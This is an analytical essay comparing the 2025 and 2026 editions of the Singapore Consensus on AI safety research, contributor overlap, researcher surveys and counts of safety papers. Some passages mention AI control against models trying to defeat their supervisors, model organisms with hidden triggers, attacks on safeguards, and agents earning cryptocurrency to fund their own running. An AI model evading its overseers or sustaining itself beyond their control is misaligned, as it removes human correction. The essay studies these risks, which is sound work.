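Song and colleagues are equally flexible about definitions. Their glossary explains how they use each term, and they make "no claims whatsoever" that their definitions are better than others. For example, a common definition of alignment requires an AI system's goals, values and behaviour to match what people intended. But they note that scientists still largely don't know what goals or values today's systems have, if any, so in practice most alignment researchers study only behaviour. A professor who finds talk of a chatbot's "values" confused can accept a definition based on behaviour, and so can an alignment researcher who expects future systems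 to have dangerous goals.

The word "control" also covers the work of both groups. Engineers use it for keeping any machine on course, for example with a thermostat. Some safety researchers, such as those at Redwood Research, use "AI control" for ways to stay safe even if a model is trying to defeat its supervisors. The glossary adopts the engineers' meaning, and the 2025 edition treats the safety researchers' problem as a special case of it. A specialist in industrial monitoring can therefore work in this area without believing that AI systems will rebel.

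The introduction is also mild. Song and colleagues explain "safe" as trustworthy, reliable and secure, and say safety research helps people adopt AI with confidence and avoids a backlash. They quote the Statement only once, in the section on loss of control, as an example of how much expert opinion varies.

### Research that rivals can share

Song and colleagues label some topics "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would benefit from sharing widely. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. The idea comes from a 2025 paper by Ben Bucknall and others on where geopolitical rivals could cooperate on AI safety.

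The reasoning is that a serious accident hurts everyone in the industry. Suppose a company has built a filter that removes instructions for making bioweapons from its training data. It loses almost nothing by giving the filter to a rival, because few customers choose a model for its knowledge of bioweapons. If it keeps the filter to itself and a terrorist uses the rival's model to make a bioweapon, governments may impose emergency rules on both companies. Bengio and colleagues name such filters as an area of mutual interest in the 2026 edition, for much the same reason.

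Other examples are risk thresholds, records of serious incidents, and warnings that a new model could help criminals. Song and colleagues make an exception for methods that draw out more of a model's dangerous abilities, which could be sensitive to share. For example, a laboratory that explains how it got a model to design a weapon also shows readers how to do the same.

The comparison with aircraft works less well for incident reports than for filters. A plane crash is public, and investigators will look for the cause whatever the manufacturer wants. An AI company may be the only one that knows about an incident, and if it reports the incident while its rivals stay silent, it will look less safe. All the companies might gain if they all reported, but each could do better by keeping quiet. Reporting incidents may therefore need a regulator or a binding agreement, whereas sharing a filter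 can be worthwhile for a company whatever the others do.

The 2026 edition defines areas of mutual interest more cautiously, as those where developers have "minimal downside risks" in collaborating, which means they would lose little but not necessarily gain. Bengio and colleagues also say that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability before they will adopt the best safety practices.

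### What changed in 2026

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 26 April 2025 | 18–19 May 2026 |
| Countries | 11 | 13 |
| Committee | 8 people | 14 people, including all 8 from 2025 |
| Publication | 12 days after the meeting | July, at least six weeks after the meeting |
| Areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three and societal resilience |
| Guide for policymakers | None | Seven policy areas |
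| Advice on AI agents | No separate report | Companion report with ten principles |

Societal resilience had one paragraph at the end of the control chapter in 2025 and has its own chapter in 2026. The new chapter covers tracking how people use AI, responding to incidents, and designing institutions for a world with many AI agents (systems that can plan and act with little human oversight). Bengio and colleagues say they expanded the topic because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. For example, one large competition produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI products. If attackers will sometimes get through, it makes sense to study how to patch software faster, or how to screen commercial orders for DNA that someone could use to make a pathogen.

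The new chapter fits awkwardly within the agenda's scope, because both editions exclude policy research. It recommends designing markets, reputation systems and contracts for AI agents, which is at least as much a job for economists and lawyers as for computer scientists.

The guide for policymakers sorts the research by the problems officials deal with, such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child safety, and mental health. An official responsible for child safety can look up the relevant filters and detection tools without reading the chapters on specification and verification.

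The companion report is about what companies should do now. Three of its ten principles apply to the design of an agent. Developers should give it only the access its task requires, so that an agent that books flights can read a calendar but not the payroll. They should also give it an identity that others can trace and keep records that an auditor can check. Three more principles apply to testing and release. Developers should validate an agent before they deploy it, make it resist attacks, and check that it stays stable among other agents. The last four apply while the agent is running, when people should be able to monitor it, interrupt it, understand what it is doing and overrule it. According to Bengio and colleagues, the evidence and tools behind the principles vary a lot. Some principles are well established, while those about many agents working together still need research.

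The writers are also franker in 2026. Most sections now open with short notes on recent progress, advantages and challenges. In 2025, Song and colleagues wrote that mechanistic interpretability "uniquely" allows researchers to assess what happens inside a model. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear how much unique practical value the technique has. They also warn that better scalable oversight methods could make things worse if developers use them to build systems that people cannot reliably monitor.

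"Guaranteed safety by design" is now part of a shorter section, with a note that current methods are not practical for the most advanced systems. The main report no longer includes the passage on corrigibility (building a system that lets authorised people correct it or switch it off), though the companion report covers some of the same ground under interruptibility. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute did much of the early work on corrigibility, and Malo Bourgon, who took part on its behalf in 2025, is not on the 2026 list. His absence and the removal may be unrelated, and Bengio and colleagues do not explain why they removed material.

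In 2025 Song and colleagues wrote that experts had reached no consensus on how likely a loss of control was, and quoted the Report on how widely opinions differed. The 2026 section on the same subject leaves this out. There, Bengio and colleagues still say that current systems cannot escape control, but add that there are "credible fears" that some AI systems may soon behave like an invasive species on the internet. They point to agents that already earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. The second edition of the Report dropped a similar explanation of why experts disagree, so readers of either document now learn less about the sceptics' views.

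### Open-weight models in both editions

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can filter requests and block users, but someone who has downloaded a model can switch off any filter and retrain the model on harmful examples, and the developer cannot take back the downloaded copy.

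The 2025 edition discusses this problem in one paragraph of a section on robustness and mentions it briefly in a passage on tracing where models come from. Song and colleagues report that the best methods of protecting a model against tampering often failed after a few dozen steps of retraining, each a small adjustment to the parameters. They suggest changing how developers first train models, or teaching models harmless but false information about dangerous subjects.

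In 2026 open-weight models have their own section, a glossary entry and a heading in the guide for policymakers. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are between 3 and 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. Developers of closed models had recently rated their own systems as high-risk for cyber and biological misuse, and had added safeguards that do not work on open models. If a closed model acquires a dangerous ability, people could therefore have only 3 to 12 months to prepare before an open-weight model has it too. This estimate also supports the new chapter on resilience. Bengio and colleagues add that open-weight video models have contributed to a large increase in sexual deepfakes.

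The research problems are also more specific. One team filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data and found that the model was more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as models protected after training. Bengio and colleagues therefore describe data filtering as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove, though nobody yet knows which other abilities it works for. Methods that make a finished model "unlearn" a subject still fail after several hundred steps of retraining. Bengio and colleagues also ask developers to retrain their own models for harmful purposes before release, as an attacker would, to find out how harmful the result could be.

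The authorship may have helped make the topic more prominent. Stephen Casper, one of five writing coordinators in 2025 and one of three lead writers in 2026, co-wrote at least three of the papers cited in the new section, including the filtering study. But circumstances had also changed, and a group meeting in May 2026 would probably have given the topic more space whoever the writers were.

The section is careful to be fair to both sides. Bengio and colleagues say that open-weight models spread power more widely and help safety researchers, and that some closed models might concentrate too much power. The 2026 list includes staff of Meta and Alibaba, which have both released open-weight models, and of Anthropic, which keeps its models closed.

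### Does the list put one problem before another?

The organisers wrote on their page that the 2025 conference was for "identifying and prioritising" research areas. Song and colleagues identified many areas but hardly prioritised them. They excluded policy research, and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues excluded narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Each edition has more than 20 sections, and almost any technical safety project within those limits fits into one of them. Both editions call for more work on interpretability, off-switches and better benchmarks, so a grant officer with money for three projects will need some other way to choose.

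To rank problems, a committee would have to estimate how much harm a solution would prevent, how many people are already working on it, and how much progress extra money would buy. The 2025 edition rarely discusses these questions. One exception is research on "model organisms", which are AI systems that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, to see whether safety methods can detect it. Song and colleagues cite a survey that found too little work of this kind. The 2026 edition has no section on model organisms and no explanation of whether the gap has closed.

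In the 2026 policy guide, Bengio and colleagues promise "the research directions experts judge most urgent". They list roughly 35 directions under seven headings, but they do not rank the headings or the directions within them, or explain how the experts judged urgency. The 2026 edition does contain some comparisons, however. Bengio and colleagues call research on AI's effects on society greatly under-emphasised and say that better tests for dangerous abilities may be critical within months. On child safety, they write that the science is comparatively mature and that the obstacle is getting companies to adopt it. A funder could reasonably conclude that a better test for cyber abilities is a higher priority than a new method for detecting child abuse images.

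The Singapore Consensus goes further in its conclusion, where it doubts that a lack of research is even the main obstacle to managing AI risks. It says that researchers had predicted some of the past year's incidents and had known for years how to prevent them. That is a surprising admission in a document that asks for more research funding, and it makes the request more credible.

The organisers could have ranked the topics using the Delphi method, which Song and colleagues list among the tools for assessing AI risks. In this method, experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. The organisers could have asked each participant to divide 100 points among the topics, then published the averages and the spread. Readers would then have known whether the experts agreed that, say, tests for dangerous abilities mattered most, or were split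 into two camps.

There are good reasons not to publish a ranking, but they are arguments against following one blindly. If everyone worked on the top problem, the next researcher would soon be more useful on the tenth. People also have different skills, and a cryptographer should not switch to psychology just because it ranked first. The average scores would depend on whom the organisers had invited, and company staff might favour the work that their employers already do. The organisers could have avoided most of these problems by naming five neglected topics, or by publishing the spread of opinion without any order.

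### What an unranked list can still do

The strongest case for the current list comes from its hosts. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA officials argue that the 2025 edition gives countries a common language and a shared research roadmap, and encourages universities to take up safety research. They have an interest in its success, but their point about language is sound. Engineers, for instance, distinguish validation ("did I build the right system?") from verification ("did I build the system right?"). A chatbot that flatters its users exactly as its specification requires passes verification but fails validation. Research groups that use these words the same way can quickly tell whether they are working on the same problem.

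A broad list is also more useful to a newcomer than a short one. A statistician who knows nothing about alignment can find her own subject in the 2025 section on measurement, which says that current tests of AI systems lack precision and repeatability. She can show her head of department that Bengio and Russell put their names to the document, without having to defend any view about extinction. If the organisers had ranked the topics and placed measurement eighteenth, she would have had a reason not to start work on it.

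The list also brought American and Chinese scientists together on a scale that few other documents on AI safety had matched. The 2025 participants from China came mainly from universities and research institutes. In 2026, staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei joined them, alongside staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Bengio and colleagues state in their conclusion that an adversarial race between global powers is not in the interest of any nation's people, a political claim that goes well beyond a list of technical problems.

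Neither list of contributors includes a US federal official, and the only American government office on the 2025 list is New York City's. Ranking the priorities would probably have made it harder to bring the company staff together. A company that gives its models away and one that sells access to them can both accept that open-weight safety deserves research, but they would have found it much harder to agree on whether it matters more than the oversight of closed models.

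## Do the documents speak for AI researchers as a whole?

The organisers in Singapore chose whom to invite, and many of those they invited had already signed the Statement or worked on the Report. The published lists of names show how many people signed or worked on more than one of the documents.

### The same names on several lists

At least 47 people are on the lists of two or more documents. Four of them are on all four lists, six are on three, and 37 are on two, including Lan Xue and Stephen Casper. These are the ten with three or more:

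| Person | Statement | Science paper | Report | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Signer | Author | Chair, both editions | Committee, both editions |
| Stuart Russell | Signer | Author | Senior adviser, both | Committee, both |
| Dawn Song | Signer | Author | Senior adviser, 2025 | Committee, both |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Signer | Author | Senior adviser, both | Committee, both |
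| Geoffrey Hinton | Signer | Author | Senior adviser, both | – |
| Tegan Maharaj | Signer | Author | – | Committee, both |
| Jeff Clune | Signer | Author | – | Participant, 2025 |
| Andrew Yao | – | Author | Senior adviser, both | Committee, 2026 |
| Sören Mindermann | – | Author | Scientific lead, 2025; adviser to the Chair, 2026 | Writing coordinator, both |
| Yi Zeng | Signer | – | China's nominee, 2025 | Participant, 2025 |

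The count combines the two editions of a document into one list. For the Statement, it uses the signers whom the Center for AI Safety displayed in October 2024. For the Report, it uses the Chair, the writers and the advisers of both editions, plus the 2025 advisory panel, because the 2026 edition names only the countries and organisations that nominated its panel. It leaves out reviewers and administrative staff, and allows for different spellings and changes of employer. Including later signers and the 2026 panel could raise the total.

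The Science paper has the most people in common with the other documents. Fifteen of its 25 authors signed the Statement, and three more (Yao, Xue and Mindermann) worked on the Report or the Singapore Consensus.

The Report drew on a much wider group. Only seven of the 96 contributors listed in its 2025 edition signed the Statement, and 81 are on none of the other three lists. Governments and international organisations nominated 31 of those 81, and some of the nominees are officials or lawyers rather than AI researchers. The other 50 are writers and senior advisers. Of the 113 people named in the 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus, 25 are also on at least one of the other lists.

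The overlap is much greater among the people who shape the texts. Seven of the eight members of the 2025 Singapore committee are on at least one other list, as are nine of the 14 members of the 2026 committee. Mindermann co-wrote the Science paper, was scientific lead of the Report's first edition and coordinated the writing of both Singapore documents. Casper helped coordinate the writing of both Singapore documents and wrote for both editions of the Report. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, wrote for both editions of the Report and helped coordinate the 2026 Singapore document.

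A small group has led the drafting each time, while a larger group, different for each document, has commented or signed. The larger groups are partly separate evidence of agreement. But a politician who cites "four international documents" as proof of a consensus is not citing four independent judgments, because Bengio was involved in all of them.

The repetition may be innocent, since organisers want eminent people who know the subject and will give up their time, and few people qualify. Even so, a committee that recruits from its own previous projects will rarely meet researchers who doubt the basic premise.

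### Where the Singapore participants worked

The 2025 Singapore edition is the easiest document to sort by sector because Song and colleagues list an employer beside every name. When someone has two employers, the table uses the first one listed.

| Sector | People | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 37 | 33% | Tsinghua, MIT, National University of Singapore |
| Governments and public bodies | 31 | 27% | AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea; Chinese Academy of Sciences |
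| Nonprofits | 26 | 23% | Redwood Research, Apollo Research, Future of Life Institute |
| Companies | 19 | 17% | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft |

Some of these decisions are debatable. The table counts Mila and Toronto's Vector Institute as universities because both work closely with universities, and it counts state-backed laboratories in Shanghai and Beijing as public bodies. If the five people from Mila and Vector were counted under nonprofits instead, universities would have 32 people and nonprofits 31.

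On either count, about two-thirds of the people on the list work outside universities. Much of the most advanced AI research happens in companies, so this is not a fault in itself, but only 19 people came from companies, and several of those companies are small firms that test or secure other people's AI systems. About 20 of the 26 nonprofit staff work for organisations devoted to AI safety or governance, so these organisations supplied nearly a fifth of the list. By the estimate in the Science paper, only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. It makes sense to invite safety researchers to a meeting on safety research, but their agreement that the subject needs more work is weak evidence of what specialists in computer vision or machine translation think.

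The Singapore list gives signers' employers but not their disciplines. The Statement's list often gives both, so readers can see which fields the Center for AI Safety reached. More than 20 signers are philosophers and about 20 are physicists or astronomers, but only one is an anthropologist and one a professor of history. The social sciences are better represented in the Report, whose 2025 advisers included the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas. Some AI ethics researchers stayed away, but others helped with the writing.

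### Critics who stayed out and critics who joined

Yann LeCun signed the mild open letter of 2015 but is on none of the four lists. He has long publicly dismissed the fear that AI will wipe out humanity. When the Statement came out, The Decoder noted that he and Meta were absent. But at least two Meta employees did sign, other Meta staff went to both Singapore meetings, and the company reviewed both full editions of the Report. LeCun's own views therefore explain his absence better than a boycott by Meta would.

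A missing signature is usually weak evidence of a researcher's views. The researcher may have disagreed, may dislike group statements, or may never have been asked. In 2023, a forum commenter who noticed that LeCun had not signed said they did not know whether anyone had invited him. LeCun has made his position clear in public, but most people who did not sign have never published a view on extinction, so neither side can count them as supporters.

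Among AI-ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, are on none of the lists. The first edition of the Report did include contributions from Deborah Raji of Berkeley, known for her audits of commercial AI systems; Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon, who studies fairness; and Emma Strubell, known for her work on AI's energy use. None of the three wrote for the second edition, which dropped the sections on bias and the environment.

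Fifteen of the 28 members of the first edition's writing group did not return, including people who worked on forecasting and computer security. The researchers on present harms who left therefore did not necessarily do so because their subjects were dropped. Whatever the reason, researchers on present harms had less of a voice in the second edition.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known critics who took part. They argue that AI is a "normal technology" that may change society as much as electricity did, but slowly, as people and institutions adapt, and that people can keep control of it. They would rather make society better at absorbing harm than have governments plan mainly for the sudden arrival of superintelligence. Although Narayanan had co-written the critical reply to the Statement, he was a senior adviser to both full editions of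 the Report. Kapoor was a writer for both.

It is hard to tell what Narayanan and Kapoor changed. The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues has a section on building societal resilience, which the first edition lacks. That fits the approach the two recommend, but the Science paper had already listed resilience among its research problems, and the writers would probably have added the section anyway, given the growing number of incidents. The 2026 edition also dropped bias and privacy despite the two men's involvement. Outsiders cannot trace any sentence to either man without seeing the comments on the drafts.

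There is no sign that the work changed their views, so their names on the Report are not evidence that they now fear losing control of AI. They published their essay on AI as a normal technology in 2025, after the first edition came out, and then worked on the second. The Report's disclaimer allowed them to do both without contradiction. Taking part also let them correct exaggerations before publication instead of complaining afterwards. Bengio's team, meanwhile, could show that it had consulted its critics, which makes the Report more credible to readers who distrust the Statement.

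Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional society for AI researchers, was a senior adviser to both editions of the Report. But he refused to take part in a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, after reading the questions. He told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that many of the questions took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

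### What researchers say in surveys

Surveys can reach researchers who never go to a meeting in Singapore, so they are the natural way to check whether the documents represent the field's views. AI Impacts has run the longest series. Its surveys drew responses from 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Katja Grace, who leads the project, and her colleagues reported the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They kept the questions nearly identical to those in the earlier surveys to make the answers comparable.

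One question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Half of the respondents said 5% or more. Defenders of the Statement cite this finding more than any other, and it does support them, because someone who sees a 5% chance of such an outcome has good reason to want governments to reduce it. But the question combined extinction with disempowerment, so a respondent who expected people to survive but lose power to machines could give a high figure without believing that AI would kill anyone.

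Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions invited speculation about extinction without describing how it would happen. Dietterich objected that some questions told respondents to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine better than people at every task, which not every researcher believes. He also doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis before choosing a number. Grace replied that it matters whether AI researchers think the risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them.

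Other answers to the same survey show how much wording matters. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans in every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116. Most jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. If changing "tasks" to "occupations" can move a forecast by 69 years, the 5% figure could be just as sensitive to its wording.

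The survey is also not fully independent of the documents. Grace signed the Statement. Jan Brauner co-wrote both the survey paper and the Science paper, and Benjamin Weinstein-Raun, who also co-wrote the survey paper, took part in the 2026 Singapore meeting. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, partly funded the project. These ties don't make the answers false, but critics can fairly ask for confirmation by people with no stake in the result.

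The newest survey in the series, from 2024, had 1,580 respondents. Grace's project, AI Impacts, sums up their views in the headline of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". It calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own survey the year before was much larger.

The broadest survey by researchers outside the safety community comes from University College London. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers whose papers were posted online in four branches of AI between 2020 and early 2024. The team emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 replies. About 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

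O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories by hand. Only about 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues see this result as a corrective to the AI safety community's focus on speculative, long-term risks.

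But the 3.4% leaves out some closely related worries. Another 4.0% of the answers were about alignment and control, 2.0% about advanced AI such as superintelligence, 1.6% about unspecified safety fears and 1.0% about human disempowerment. These five categories add up to 12%, but the share of people who raised any of them is somewhat lower, because one answer could fall into as many as three categories. Such worries were about as common as the fear of malicious use, but still a small minority.

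O'Donovan and colleagues also asked a quite different question from AI Impacts. A researcher can see a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry most about fake videos, which she sees every week. The 3.4% does not refute the Statement, which calls for a global priority "alongside" others, but it does count against the claim that extinction is AI researchers' main concern.

The survey's other results don't fully support either camp. Only 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and 87% thought the benefits were at least equal. Two-thirds agreed that the creators of AI systems should be responsible for their effects, which supports the Science paper's call for legal liability. Most wanted advanced models to be open source, although the documents discuss the dangers of open models at length. About half thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work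 as well as people, was inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Extinction or alignment was the main worry of 5% of those who considered it inevitable and 1% of those who did not.

O'Donovan and colleagues also describe two other surveys. In one, 475 members of the AAAI answered questions about their field. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. This is compatible with the Science paper, which does not say that larger versions of today's models will be enough. Asked to choose, 77% preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing general intelligence directly. Most signers of the four documents would probably share that preference, but so would many people who dismiss the risk of extinction.

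In the other survey, published in 2025, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard asked 2,352 AI scientists about AI's effects on society and grouped them by how they saw the risks and benefits. The largest group, at 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6% were positive, 28.8% ambiguous, 9.5% sceptical and 0.2% indifferent. The Report probably suits the largest group better than the Statement does, because the Report opens with a similar combination of views and the Statement does not mention benefits.

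| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | What it asked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | About 14% | Probability of extinction or severe disempowerment | Half said 5% or more |
| AAAI members | 475 | – | Whether scaling up current approaches will produce general AI | 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely |
| Bao and colleagues | 2,352 | 8% | How they see AI's risks and benefits | 40.9% saw both as high |
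| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 | 7.6% | Their one main worry, in their own words | 3.4% named existential risk |

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and found that they, like the public, wanted more regulation of AI. Many experts therefore seem to have shared the Science paper's position on regulation.

Of the documents, the Report comes closest to what researchers say they worry about. Its 2026 edition has sections on criminal misuse, manipulation, cyberattacks, reliability and jobs, which cover most of the top answers in the London survey. But that edition dropped the earlier sections on bias (4.5%) and privacy (4.0%), which both ranked above existential risk in the survey.

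### Who answers, and who does not

Most of the researchers invited to these surveys did not answer. Scientific American reported that about 20,000 people were invited to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, so roughly 17,000 did not respond. The 7.6% response rate in London counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Only 5.3% of those invited finished it, and the analysis covers 4.3%.

The low response rate matters because there is reason to think that the people who answered differed from the rest. Suppose a third of the 20,000 researchers invited by AI Impacts would have put the risk at 5% or more, and that they were twice as likely to reply as the others, at 21% against 10.5%. About 1,400 people from each group would then have answered, so half of the respondents would be worried, compared with a third of those invited. A bigger sample would not correct this, because the extra replies would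 have the same bias.

Grace's team checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This suggests that the sample has a reasonable mix of those groups, but it can't show whether worried researchers within each group were more likely to reply, since nobody knows the opinions of those who didn't. Mitchell, who ignored her invitation, suspects that people with less email and a stronger wish to be heard are more likely to answer, which would favour junior researchers. She also points out that AI Impacts did not recruit from the main conferences on AI ethics, so these researchers are scarce in the survey as well as in the documents.

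The bias could also be in the opposite direction. O'Donovan and colleagues belong to a department that studies the social side of science, and they wanted to know about responsibility and public participation. Their questionnaire may appeal more to people who already care about inequality and the power of companies than to people who expect superintelligence in ten years, who may find it irrelevant. The team admits that its respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative. The survey was also only in English, so Chinese researchers, who made up 8% of the sample, are probably underrepresented.

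Opinions may also have changed since 2024. Between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023, the date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. Respondents in London wrote their answers when chatbots were familiar but AI agents were still rare. Newer forecasts, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), are mostly about how fast AI will progress. In that study, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would manage 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, chose 2028. That is some evidence against the suspicion that people close to AI exaggerate its progress, but the panel was not limited to AI researchers, and a forecast of what AI will be able to do doesn't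 show how dangerous it will be.

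## Did academic research move towards safety, and did the documents cause it?

Publications are better evidence of what researchers work on than surveys are, because a researcher can report being worried about AI without changing what she studies. Several teams have counted the safety papers at the main AI conferences and found that their share has risen steeply since 2023, but the counts alone cannot explain the rise.

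### Counting safety papers

The most recent count covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading general machine learning conferences, have accepted since 2019. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities work. The model put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the AI safety class, which covered the safety of advanced systems and the danger that they pursue the wrong goals.

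| Year | Safety share at the three conferences | Safety share at ten conferences (*Whose Safety?*) | Safety papers at the three conferences | All papers at the three conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | – | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | – | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | – | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% | 370 | 8,905 |
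| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | – | 999 | 11,979 |

The boundaries between the classes are blurred. A paper about chatbots that invent facts belongs under truthfulness, and one about chatbots that deceive their testers belongs under safety, but an abstract about "honesty" could fit either. The makers revised their instructions to the model until the results seemed fair to them, and they published its reasoning for every safety paper so that others can check it. They gave the model only titles and abstracts, so adding a sentence about safety to an abstract might change the paper's class.

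The count also omits preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, so it measures how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning but is a poor guide to the size of the field. *Mind the Gap!* (2025), a study of how safety and ethics researchers collaborate, covers 102,329 conference papers and also leaves out preprints.

*Whose Safety?* found nearly the same shares after adding seven conferences. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because 59% of its papers came from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and both teams used DeepSeek models, which may make the same mistakes. But the *Whose Safety?* team also ran a sample through Google's Gemma, and the two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged under either safety or ethics. High agreement was expected because most papers obviously belong under neither, but it was still high after a correction for chance (0.89, where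 1 is perfect). One of the researchers then checked 131 disputed labels by hand and agreed with the original label in 73% of cases.

Stanford HAI identified papers by keyword instead of with a language model. At six conferences, it found 276 papers on security and safety in 2023, 521 in 2024 and 641 in 2025, so the jump in 2024 doesn't depend on DeepSeek's classifications. But Stanford HAI also found that papers on "responsible AI", which includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety, have stayed at around 8% of papers at general conferences since 2019. Security and safety rose from about 25% of Stanford HAI's topic labels in 2023 to 37% in 2025, so part of the growth in safety papers may be a shift towards safety within responsible AI.

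### Why another count finds 45,000 safety papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown, whose data the Science paper used to estimate the safety share, counts far more papers. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles related to AI safety published between 2018 and 2023, only about 2% of all AI research.

ETO's definition is much broader. It covers work on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use, which includes robustness, explainability and undesired bias. A method that keeps a self-driving car's camera working in fog would be safety research under ETO's definition, but in the 55,794-paper count it would probably go under reliability. ETO leaves out research agendas and most policy research, so it would not count the Singapore Consensus. Staff labelled sample articles by hand,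 and ETO trained a classifier on those labels and applied it to all the English-language AI articles in its database. ETO describes the results as estimates.

ETO's broader definition gives a smaller share because ETO divides by a much larger total, which includes nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine. A hospital team that trains a model to read X-rays adds to the total but rarely writes about safety. People who submit to ICLR or NeurIPS are more likely to study AI models themselves.

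ETO's newer pages, which cover 2019 to 2024, list 11,829 safety articles with an American author, or 21% of all safety articles. That implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's page on AI research as a whole implies about 1.8 million articles, so the safety share would be about 3%. Both totals are approximate because they come from rounded percentages. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* also mentions improvements to the underlying database, so some of the rise from 2% to 3% may be due to better records.

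The older ETO figures show growth before any of the four documents existed. According to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, safety articles grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, or about a third every year. For 2018 to 2023 the figure was 312%, although ETO noticed an especially big jump in 2023. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed work, also finds increasing growth since 2016, and assumes that the spread of deep learning is part of the reason. Any effect the documents had would therefore be in addition to a trend that was already under way.

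### Who wrote the new papers

The study that counted 55,794 papers also searched the safety papers for ties to the established safety community. It compiled a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and looked for those names on each paper's first page and in its acknowledgements. A language model then checked each match to separate real affiliations from passing mentions.

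In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tie to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available had one. Papers without such a tie rose from four to 804, accounting for about 85% of the total increase. The makers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, but even if they had missed half of the ties in 2026, more than two-thirds of that year's papers would still have had none. The list also includes Mila, a large general AI institute, so it may overstate the role of safety specialists.

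The safety community's output grew from five papers to 150 in seven years, but the rest of the field grew much faster. This pattern would be expected if the Statement had made the subject acceptable to ordinary machine-learning researchers, but also if they had never heard of it and had started working on chatbots.

### The jump in 2024 and the calendar

Authors submit a conference paper months before it appears, so a document can affect only the conferences whose deadlines come after it. Papers for the 2023 conferences were due between September 2022 and May 2023. The last deadline, for NeurIPS, passed about two weeks before the Statement came out, so none of the 2023 papers could have been a response to it.

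| Conference year | Papers due | Notable models released in time | Documents published in time | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | September 2022 to May 2023 | ChatGPT, the first Llama, GPT-4 | The pause letter | 1.5% |
| 2024 | September 2023 to May 2024 | Llama 2, Llama 3 | The Statement; the preprint of the Science paper | 4.2% |
| 2025 | October 2024 to May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | The Science paper; the 2025 edition of the Report; the 2025 Singapore Consensus, by a week | 6.1% |
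| 2026, without NeurIPS | September 2025 to January 2026 | OpenAI's gpt-oss | The Key Updates to the Report | 8.3% |

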